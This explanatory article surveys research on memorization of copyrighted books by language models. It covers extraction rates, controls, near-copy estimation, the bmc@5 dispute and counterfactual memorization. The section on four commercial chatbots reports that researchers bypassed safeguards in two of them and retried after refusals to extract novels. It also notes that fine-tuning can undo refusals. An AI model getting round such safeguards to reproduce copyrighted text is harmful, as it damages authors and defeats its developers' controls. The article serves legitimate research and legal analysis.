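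| Model | Book | Suffixes of at least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
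| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data doesn't settle whether a model memorizes it. At the study's minimum threshold of 0.001, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96 percent of the Harry Potter book and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most models reproduced almost nothing of most books. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reported on the study's first version. In that article, Mark Lemley, a co-author of the study and a Stanford law professor who has also represented AI companies in copyright cases, said the team had expected something like one or two percent.

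None of this shows up in an average. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6 percent of the sequences that the researchers drew at random from Books3. A developer could truthfully cite that figure in court even though the model had memorized nearly all of *1984*.

A book's popularity seems to explain much of the variation. In a separate test of the Llama 3 70B family, Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization*, found that they could extract more of a book the more popular it was, probably because popular books recur in the training data. They also rebuilt nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. The seven largest models in the book study, trained by four companies, memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Repetition on the web would also explain this, since both passages contain much-quoted lines.

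Popularity can't be the only factor, though. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size, covered 4 and 6 percent. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size, so Meta's training choices, such as how often to repeat the same text, must matter too.

### Two checks on the method

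A capable model might assign a probability of 0.001 through its ordinary ability to predict text, without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues tested this with two kinds of negative control.

One test used Phi 4, a model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on books from Books3. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it cleared the threshold in only four short passages, all famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and another from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had almost certainly memorized those lines from other sources.

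The other control tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations exceeded the 0.001 threshold. Among the roughly 62,000 remaining sequences, the highest probability was about one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. A model that is only guessing therefore does not come close to 0.001 on a novelist's own prose, at least over 50 tokens.

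The researchers also lengthened the prefix, up to 800 tokens, to test whether enough context would make a model reproduce any book, even one outside its training data. Coverage of books in the training data rose and then levelled off, while coverage of the 2025 novel stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice.

### A whole book from six tokens

High coverage alone doesn't mean that someone could extract the book from the model. The tests use half of the text as prefixes, so anyone extracting the other half this way would already need the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B in one run, starting with "Mr. and Mrs. D".

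The test used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (here, eight) and drops the least probable at each step. Like greedy decoding, it gives the same result every time, but it can also find the best continuation when that continuation starts with a slightly less likely token. The model produced 50 tokens at a time. Once the context reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest text, so from then on the model worked only from its own output.

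The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading, which was their only help along the way. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. In a word-by-word comparison, the two texts scored 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

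The researchers acknowledge that this is the extreme case, and most of the books they tested could not be reproduced this way. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the companies' claim that models learn only patterns.

### Counting near-copies

Like the exact-match test, the exact-match probability ignores copies with trivial differences. Llama 1 13B's top continuation of the *Gatsby* sentence about Tom and Daisy, which ended in an ellipsis, had a probability of 14.8 percent. The exact text had 14.3 percent, and another version two edits away had 6.7 percent. Any of the three gives a reader Fitzgerald's sentence, so the risk of reproducing it is at least their sum, 35.8 percent.

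Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to substitute up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Sampling is slow as well. If a model produced a near-copy once in 100 tries on average, a researcher would need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a one in 1,000 chance takes about 100,000 tries per passage.

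*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a shortcut for estimating this risk. The program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all 800, each with its exact probability. The researcher then adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are within five token edits of the book's text. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

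The total is a lower bound, because the search may drop some near-copies. The search works because a memorized passage rarely departs from the model's most likely tokens. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. For the *Gatsby* sentence, the total was 71.6 percent, five times the probability of the exact text. So the model reproduces the sentence with at most small differences more than two times in three, compared with about one time in seven for the exact text.

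Counting near-copies also produces a large gain across many passages. On Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a greedy exact test extracted 0.61 percent and the exact probability test extracted 1.42 percent. Counting near-copies raised the 1.42 percent to 2.57 percent, while the rate for articles written after training stayed close to zero. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing near-copies brought 1,606 more passages over the threshold. For four-fifths of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, often because of a difference as small as a space next to a dash.

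### Memorized but out of reach

The threshold of 0.001 is deliberately cautious, as the 2025 novels showed. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues looked for the proper threshold by pairing books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations from older works from each newer book, then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for the older book. These thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

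By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one sequence met the threshold. Each threshold is based on a single newer book, so the comparison is weaker than it looks, but this hardly matters for most of the text. With a threshold 100,000 times stricter, 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized.

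Much of this text is too improbable to appear by sampling in practice. A 95 percent chance of seeing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹ requires about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 tries, a budget Cooper and colleagues treat as realistic, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out word for word and 18.7 percent nearly word for word. They propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with the newer book and comes out within a stated number of tries.

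The distinction could matter in court, because whether the weights contain a copy and whether users receive one are separate questions. Whether extraction is realistic also depends on how many people try. One person would need about a thousand tries, on average, to get a passage with a probability of 0.001, but if a million users each happened to type its prefix, about a thousand would get it.

### Four commercial models

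These measurements don't carry over directly to commercial chatbots, because outsiders usually can't see the models' probabilities and developers train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

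The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically its first sentence or two, and asked for the continuation. If the reply matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more until the model refused, its output indicated the end of the book, or they reached a fixed number of requests. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers first had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1.

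Their score had to tolerate small errors without rewarding chance matches. A program finds matching runs of words, joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards anything under 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the length of the book, so Output A, which would have no blocks left, would score zero.

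For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | yes |

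Claude also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. The copies had flaws; the *Gatsby* text, for instance, repeated long passages. Most of the other runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The opening request failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, and for the negative control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four had finished training.

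A small percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run, so the table isn't a ranking, and they decline to say that Claude memorizes more than the others. Extraction is also an impractical way to get a novel, since the Claude copy cost $120.

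GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero for reproducing *A Game of Thrones*, but the text it produced was recognizably a retelling of the book's prologue. In it, a pale shape slips between the trees, a tall, gaunt shadow steps out, and Ser Waymar faces the Others alone. The researchers searched the novel for phrases from this text and didn't find them. They noticed similar retellings from all four models and left them for others to study.

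These models are now more than a year old, and there seems to be no comparable public test of their successors. Tests of open-weight models are a little more up to date. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) used the 0.001 threshold on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found sequences above it in copyrighted books.

### What a success or a failure proves

An extracted block of several thousand words is very likely memorized, since it is too long to match the book by chance and the prompt supplied only a sentence or two. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own machine and be sure that no search engine is feeding it text. With a commercial model, outsiders have to trust that this isn't happening, although a system that was secretly looking books up might have been expected to find the July 2025 novel as well.

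A model that reproduces a whole novel in order very likely learned it from a copy of the novel, since hardly anything else contains the full text. Reproducing a short famous passage proves only that the passage was somewhere in the training data, as Phi 4's quotations showed.

Extracting a passage from a model proves much less about the model's other outputs. Suppose the prefix test on the scroll passage gives a probability of 0.6. The weights then contain the passage, and the developer can't plausibly say that the ten-word run about the dog in output A is a coincidence. But 0.6 is the probability that the model produces the suffix when given 50 tokens of the novel. The user who asked for a scene about workmen near Vesuvius supplied none of those tokens, and in earlier experiments ordinary prompts drew out far less training text than the openings of documents did. To learn what the user's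 request tends to produce, a researcher would have to run it many times and look for the novel's wording in the results.

The 0.6 makes no difference to output C, which shares only history with the novel. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B's near-perfect copy of Harry Potter doesn't make every story it writes about a school for wizards a copy.

A failed extraction is even weaker evidence because it can have many causes. The prefix may be too short. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. Safeguards may also block the output. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter in the main experiment, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can also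 undo a refusal. Finally, memorized text may be too improbable to appear in samples, like most of what Llama has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*.

A chatbot's refusal to continue a novel is almost no evidence about whether its weights contain the text. The result for *Killer Instinct* is stronger evidence that the model had not memorized the book, because the researchers had the weights, tested the entire book and found that its sentences were about as predictable as those of a book the model had never seen. Cooper and colleagues would still not claim that the model had memorized none of it, since another prompt or kind of search might extract some of the text.

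## The dispute over short fragments

An ordinary extraction test prompts a model with some of the book's own words, even if only the first sentence. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu and colleagues instead gave models a summary of each passage, and reported that commercial models could then reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper argued in a September 2026 critique that these percentages are not valid evidence of memorization. The two sides disagree about whether the models recalled the books or rebuilt parts of them from the summaries.

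Cooper has a stake in the question because Cooper co-wrote rival studies of book extraction, including the tests on open-weight models and on commercial chatbots. Cooper sent the lead author some of the objections in March 2026, before the paper came out, and decided to make the objections public after would-be plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in copyright cases.

### From summaries back to books

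Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further training (fine-tuning) in expanding plot summaries into full prose, then tested each model on 81 books excluded from that training. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning used other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it used only novels by Haruki Murakami. If a model fine-tuned on Murakami then produces a page of Margaret Atwood, it must have learned that page before the fine-tuning.

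They score each book with a metric called book memorization coverage, or bmc@5, where 5 is the shortest run of words that counts. It works like this:

1. The researchers split the book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words.
2. GPT-4o summarizes each excerpt in about half as many words, naming the characters and keeping the original order of sentences.
3. The model under test receives the summary and a request for a passage of the excerpt's length in the author's style. It answers 100 times.
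4. A program compares every answer with the whole book and finds each run of five or more matching words.
5. It trims from each run any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keeps the rest only if at least five consecutive words remain.
6. It marks the surviving words in the book, pooling all the answers for all the excerpts.

> bmc@5 = words of the book marked at least once ÷ all words of the book

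A novel with 300 excerpts gets 30,000 answers, which total about 100 times the length of the book. A word counts as covered if at least one answer matches it. A phrase that occurs six times in the book counts as covered in all six places, even if only one answer contains it.

### What the models produced

Coverage averaged 35 percent for the 30 books by authors the models had just trained on and 49 percent for the 51 books tested after training on Murakami. The highest score was GPT-4o's 91.9 percent for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Without the further training, GPT-4o covered between 3.5 and 15.3 percent of each book. The longest run of words from a book in any single answer was 467, from *The Hunger Games*.

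About 40 percent of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different excerpt of the book than the one summarized, compared with 21 percent for Gemini and 14 percent for DeepSeek. This is good evidence of recall, because a summary of one scene can hardly supply the exact wording of another.

The three models' scores also rose and fell together from book to book, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between each pair (1 would be perfect agreement). The models reproduced largely the same words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorized the same texts from overlapping training data. That may be right, but all three models received the same summaries. If the summaries contained clues to the wording, every model would have had the same clues in the same places, so the agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

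To find out whether the models could have picked up the text from scattered web pages, Liu and colleagues searched for the 50 longest runs from each book in two collections of web text, of 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens. About 90 percent of the very longest runs had no exact match. Many turned up when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, but about 13 percent of the runs over 150 words were still missing. Of the 81 books, 80 are in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis, and Liu and colleagues regard this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. The search makes stray quotations a less likely source, but it can't distinguish a pirated copy from a purchased one that a developer scanned, or from a web page missing from both web collections.

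### Rebuilding a passage from its summary

Cooper objects to the percentages. They count matches as short as five words, far below the usual 50-token minimum for claiming extraction, and elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues treat 20 words as the length that matters. Cooper's example of a weak match is "two cups on the table", which a model might have memorized or simply written. The released code also splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words and some five-word matches are really shorter. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no answer contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to expand.

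Cooper's other main objection is prompt leakage, which happens when the prompt supplies the words that the researcher then finds in the output. The scroll novel can show how this gets past the trimming step. Suppose GPT-4o summarizes the 61-word passage as follows:

> Tommaso brings home a scroll in his hat. His brother is eager to read the first line, so they slide a butter knife under its edge, and the scroll falls apart.

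A model that has never seen the novel expands this into a scene:

> Tommaso set his hat on the table with the scroll in it. His brother wanted to read the first line before anyone else. They slid a butter knife under the edge without a word.

Two runs in this answer match the novel. The trimming works as intended on one of them, "his brother wanted to read the first line before", which is nine words long. The program removes the five words "to read the first line" because they also appear in the summary, then discards the remaining pieces of three words and one word.

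The other run is "they slid a butter knife under the edge", and all eight words still count. The summary has "slide" and "its" where the novel has "slid" and "the", so the two share no run of five words here. The model only had to change the tense and one small word. Another of the 100 answers might end "and it fell apart in their hands", which matches six more words of the novel. That would bring coverage to 14 of 61 words, or 23 percent, for a model with no memory of the book.

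The summary doesn't mention the dog, however, so if an answer ended with a dog that sneezed black all evening, that detail could not have come from the prompt. bmc@5 does not distinguish that kind of match from the butter knife.

The released code also instructs GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail, which makes the model more likely to rebuild the passage. Cooper found no such instruction for the other two models. Cooper doesn't claim that the models were only rearranging the summaries, but says the procedure can't show when they were.

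### One novel under three conditions

Liu and colleagues did run a control for the possibility that expanding summaries produces high scores by itself. They trained the models on machine-written stories instead of real novels, gave the stories an invented author, and tested the models on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Further training | Coverage (bmc@5) | Longest run in one answer |
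|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3% | 425 words |

Liu and colleagues originally described the result for synthetic stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that if 19.4 percent is close to zero in a control, it can't also mean in the main experiments that a model has memorized a fifth of a book. The middle row does suggest a problem with the metric. After training on synthetic stories, coverage tripled but the longest run stayed at 18 words, so the increase did not come from long recitation.

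The bottom row is harder to explain without memorization. The model produced 551 different runs of more than 20 words, so it was plainly reciting a good deal of Atwood. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect. But Cooper points out that training on literary prose might also make a model better at turning a detailed summary into sentences like a novelist's. If so, part of the rise from 19.4 to 72.3 percent would come from the model getting better at rebuilding text from a summary. The control changes what the models trained on last, but the book under test was very probably in their original training data each time.

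### What the revised paper adds

The latest version of the paper addresses several of these points, although its reference list doesn't include Cooper's critique and there seems to be no separate reply. In the new abstract, Liu and colleagues say only that synthetic stories yield much less extraction, but their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still says "near-zero". More usefully, the new version shows how much of the coverage comes from runs of each length, a breakdown that Cooper had criticized the paper for omitting.

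| Share of covered words in runs of | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the same author | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Models trained on Murakami | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

Most of the coverage therefore comes from runs that Cooper considers too short to count. Multiplying these shares by the average scores suggests that runs of 50 words or more cover about 3 percent of a typical book after training on Murakami and less than 1 percent after training on the same author.

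Long runs account for much more of the highest scores. GPT-4o covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6 percent of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The highest scores therefore have the strongest evidence behind them, and more ordinary scores, such as 35 or 40 percent, have the weakest. Still, about half of the 85.9 percent score for *Twilight* depends on shorter runs.

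Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered each other by 0.9 percent on average, and comparing a book with a model's answers for an unrelated book gave an average of 11.1 percent. Both figures are well below the averages of 35 and 49 percent, which they take as confirmation that their results reflect memorization. But 11.1 percent is almost a third of the lower average and more than half of the lowest individual score, 19.6 percent for Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*. It also can't include any prompt leakage, because the summaries described a different book. Estimating the false positives in the real test would require summaries of the book under test.

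Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each excerpt's wording and content its summary preserved, across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model. On average, the summaries kept 57 percent of the names in an excerpt. Fuller summaries hardly led to longer verbatim runs, with correlations between −0.04 and +0.08. This is good evidence that the summaries don't cause the long runs, but Cooper had already said that reassembling a summary could not produce a 200-word run. The test used the longest run for each excerpt, not its coverage, so it has little bearing on the five-to-nine-word fragments.

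### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that the long runs show memorization and that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Cooper considers it very plausible that further training could reveal large amounts of memorized copyrighted text in leading models, and some of Cooper's co-authors had already recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without training as an assistant. The version without assistant training covered up to 92 percent of a book, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The assistant covered 10.5 to 24.5 percent, and further training on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

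They also disagree about what a high score would mean for an author's sales. Liu and colleagues argue that the outputs could substitute for the books. Cooper responds that a "covered" book is scattered in fragments across thousands of answers, which no one could put in order without the book, and that writing the summaries also requires a copy. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's answers alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. These objections to the substitution claim are reasonable, but they don't bear on whether the weights contain the text.

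A negative control could settle the dispute over the percentages. It would put new books through the same procedure of further training, summaries, 100 answers and trimming, and pair each with an older book by the same author, as Cooper and colleagues did for Llama. GPT-4o covered 38 percent of Emily Henry's *Beach Read*, though no single answer matched more than 17 consecutive words of an excerpt. Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* came out in 2025, a year after GPT-4o. If GPT-4o, further trained on Murakami, also covered 38 percent of the new novel, the score for *Beach Read* would be no evidence of memorization. If it covered about 11 percent, the chance level, most of the score for *Beach Read* would probably reflect memorization, even though no individual fragment could prove it.

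## Comparing models trained with and without the work

Testing a model on a newer novel by the same author shows how it handles text it has never seen, but one novel may be easier to predict than the other. A more direct experiment keeps the text the same and changes the training. A researcher trains one model on a collection that includes the scroll novel and another on the same collection without it, then gives both the same test. If only the first model can finish the sentence about the dog, it can do so because it was trained on the novel.

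This comparison is close to the question a US court asks about actual copying, because independent creation defeats an infringement claim. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court described two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original, and both can be copyrighted. A model that never trained on the novel is like a poet who never read it. How often it writes about a dog that sneezes soot shows how easily the scene arises without copying.

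### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score:

> mem(x) = average of M on x, for models trained with x − average of M on x, for models trained without x

Here x is a training document and M measures how well a model does on it. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable next token is the right one, given the true text up to that point. The formula uses averages because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights, so two models whose training data differ by one document also differ for reasons unrelated to it.

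Suppose a researcher trains eight models, four with the scroll novel and four without. The test covers two passages from the book, the standard notice that reserves all rights and the sentence about the dog. These accuracies are invented:

| Passage | Four models trained with the novel | Average | Four models trained without it | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
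| The dog | 0.92, 0.88, 0.94, 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Testing only the models trained with the novel would make both passages look memorized. The other four models, trained without it, show that reproducing the notice does not depend on training on this book. They also get 30 percent of the dog sentence right without having seen it, because words like "and" and "not" are easy to guess.

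An extraction test does not include models trained without the text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that using such a test therefore means assuming those models would score zero. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short or simple one, as the 10-token matches in the Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 showed.

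### Twelve hundred small models

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the same two million documents, because training separate models for every document would be impractical. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so one set of models could score every document. They did this for three collections (news, general web pages and English Wikipedia), using 1,200 models in all. To check that 400 was enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings. Agreement was already levelling off near its maximum at 96 models per group.

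Oddly formatted text scored highest, such as an announcement in capital letters about job discrimination (0.65) and a recipe for pork and noodle soup (0.58). News reports about specific events came next, including one about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension (0.28). Automated posts about stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04. Some of the most difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them.

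Repetition lowers this score, although it makes text easier to extract. About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-duplicate in the collection, and among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). When one copy of a text is left out of training, the model can still learn it from the others. A score near zero can therefore mean that the text is generic, or that it is so widely copied that removing one copy makes no difference. If a researcher removed one copy of *Harry Potter* and left the rest, the score would probably be low even if the model could recite the book.

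The models were tiny by current standards, with about 112 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They went through their training data 60 times, while large models often see most of their text only once. On news, they correctly predicted 48 percent of the tokens in documents they had trained on and 31 percent in new ones. The experiment shows which kinds of text leave the clearest trace, but its scores are weak evidence of how much a large commercial model memorizes.

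### Inserting passages at random

Adding text to a collection takes less computation than repeatedly retraining without it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added short passages from out-of-copyright books and recent Wikipedia articles to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly chose how many times each passage would appear, from 0 to 256. Beforehand, they deleted 7,540 documents that already matched the inserted material. They also trained comparison models with nothing inserted.

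Because the draw was random, the passages with zero copies don't differ on average from the others in age, style or difficulty. One model can therefore supply both sides of the comparison, at least for groups of passages. The aim is to measure how memorization grows, unlike planting unique texts to catch unauthorized use.

Memorization increased with the number of copies relative to the size of the collection. For the same number of copies, it was weaker in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage. When the researchers inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Passages inserted only during the last quarter were memorized more strongly than those spread throughout training.

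A passage can affect a model well before an extraction test detects it. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted it significantly better than passages it had never seen. The model's ability to continue the passage word for word showed no significant difference until 16 copies. With a single copy, standard methods for telling inserted book passages from omitted ones scored at most 0.55 on the largest model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 64 copies they scored above 0.98.

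Small models memorized passages from popular books no more easily than passages from obscure ones, and large models only slightly more easily. Tests on whole books found popular titles much easier to extract, but Wei and colleagues fixed the number of copies, whereas nobody controls how many copies of *Harry Potter* end up in ordinary training data. The two findings are consistent if popular books are easier to extract mainly because they are repeated more often.

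Wei and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate memory of wording from memory of facts. In the first, they took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one of each pair at random into the training data, and checked which wording the model found more probable. Because the two sentences say the same thing, a preference for the inserted one can only come from memory of its wording. In the second, they trained models on many paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt contained only a name, the larger model did better with paraphrases than with exact copies, provided it had seen many of them. So a model can learn what a text says without memorizing any one version of it. The developer of a model that wrote output C would want to show roughly this.

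### Before and after training

Neither design helps with a model that already exists. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, Lesci and colleagues offer another way to estimate what a text contributed. They borrow a method that economists use to study new policies, called difference-in-differences:

> memorization = (score after − score before, for texts in the batch) − (score after − score before, for texts never used)

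A batch is the group of texts that a model trains on in one step. Suppose that a model's accuracy on passages from the scroll novel rises from 0.30 to 0.42 when it trains on them. Over the same period, its accuracy on comparable passages outside the training data rises from 0.31 to 0.35, because the model is improving in general. The estimate is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08. (Lesci and colleagues actually scored texts by the logarithm of their probability.)

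The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, but they can start at different levels. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. If reviews that quote the novel came earlier in training, though, the "before" score already includes what the model learned from them, and the estimate covers only what the novel added.

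Lesci and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose data and checkpoints are public. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unused ones at 96 points during the first pass through the data. Models generally did better on sequences they had just trained on, but much of the gain then faded. By the end of the pass, many groups of sequences showed no significant effect, and the effect was strongest for the sequences seen last. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing measurable.

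This method is useful in a legal dispute mainly because it measures one particular model. Lesci and colleagues note that retraining shows what models of a certain design tend to memorize. A plaintiff, however, wants to know about the model the defendant sold. But the method's estimates are averages for groups of texts, so they can't show whether the model memorized the sentence about the dog. They also require the checkpoints and the order of the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

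### A comparison inside one model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, do away with the second model altogether. They compare the probability of a suffix s after its own prefix p with its probability after random prefixes:

> ratio = P(s | p) ÷ P(s)

Their example is the prefix "The murder was committed by" followed by "John Doe". A model may give this name a high probability because it is a common placeholder in all kinds of text. To estimate P(s), they averaged the probability of the suffix after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They count a sequence as memorized only if the suffix is probable enough after its own prefix and the ratio of that probability to P(s) is above a threshold. The name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate special prosecutor, had a ratio of 3.0 in a sentence fragment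 about him. The name "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358 in a fragment about the club's misguided members.

To check the ratio against retraining, Tiwari and colleagues picked 50 sequences from a small Wikipedia collection and trained a separate model without each one. The ratio's correlation with counterfactual memorization was 0.71. They also applied the ratio to Meta's older OPT and LLaMA models. In the largest of these, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that counted as memorized on probability alone failed the second condition. About 40 percent also failed in a set of 50-token suffixes from passages known to occur only once in the training data.

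The 90 percent comes from names only four tokens long, so these percentages don't mean that most extracted book passages are false positives. The threshold for the ratio is a matter of judgment, since Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average for sequences they considered easy to predict.

A more basic difficulty is that the ratio measures whether a suffix depends on its prefix, not whether it depends on the training data. If the prefix counts from 1 to 30, a capable model continues with 31, but it would almost never do so after a random prefix. The ratio would be very large even though the model had memorized nothing. Conversely, a software licence that a model recites after almost any prompt would have a low ratio even though the model had memorized it. Tiwari and colleagues recognize that more exposure can raise both probabilities, and they recommend the ratio for ranking sequences,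 not as a substitute for retraining. They have tested it only on base models, because training a model as an assistant changes which prefixes count as typical.

### Works published after the cutoff

The easiest "without" case is a book published after the model's training data ended, because nobody has to remove it from the data. The extraction studies used such books as negative controls. The weakness is that the older and newer books differ in publication date as well as in whether the model trained on them.

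Wei and colleagues describe a flaw in WikiMIA, a benchmark that treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as training data and later articles as unseen. Other researchers found that superficial features, such as references to dates, were enough to separate the two groups. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark by recognizing recent articles, without detecting any memorization.

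A difference in dates matters less when the effect is large. Apart from a few quotations and the copyright notice, Emily Henry's 2025 novel fell so far below the extraction threshold that no difference in dates could plausibly account for the gap. Smaller effects are more open to doubt. Chatbots overlapped more with web text when they wrote about news from before their training ended, but a model writing about later events also lacks the names and background facts that help it produce ordinary phrases.

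### From a measurement to a guarantee

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the same comparison to define a model that is safe to release. For every copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model that trained without access to C. The released model p must then satisfy this condition for every prompt x and every possible output y:

> p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

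A model that meets the condition is called k-near access-free, after the legal element of access. Because k is measured in bits, each extra bit doubles the maximum ratio of the released model's probability of producing a given output to the safe model's. The same limit applies to the two models' chances of copying C, since each is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs substantially similar to C.

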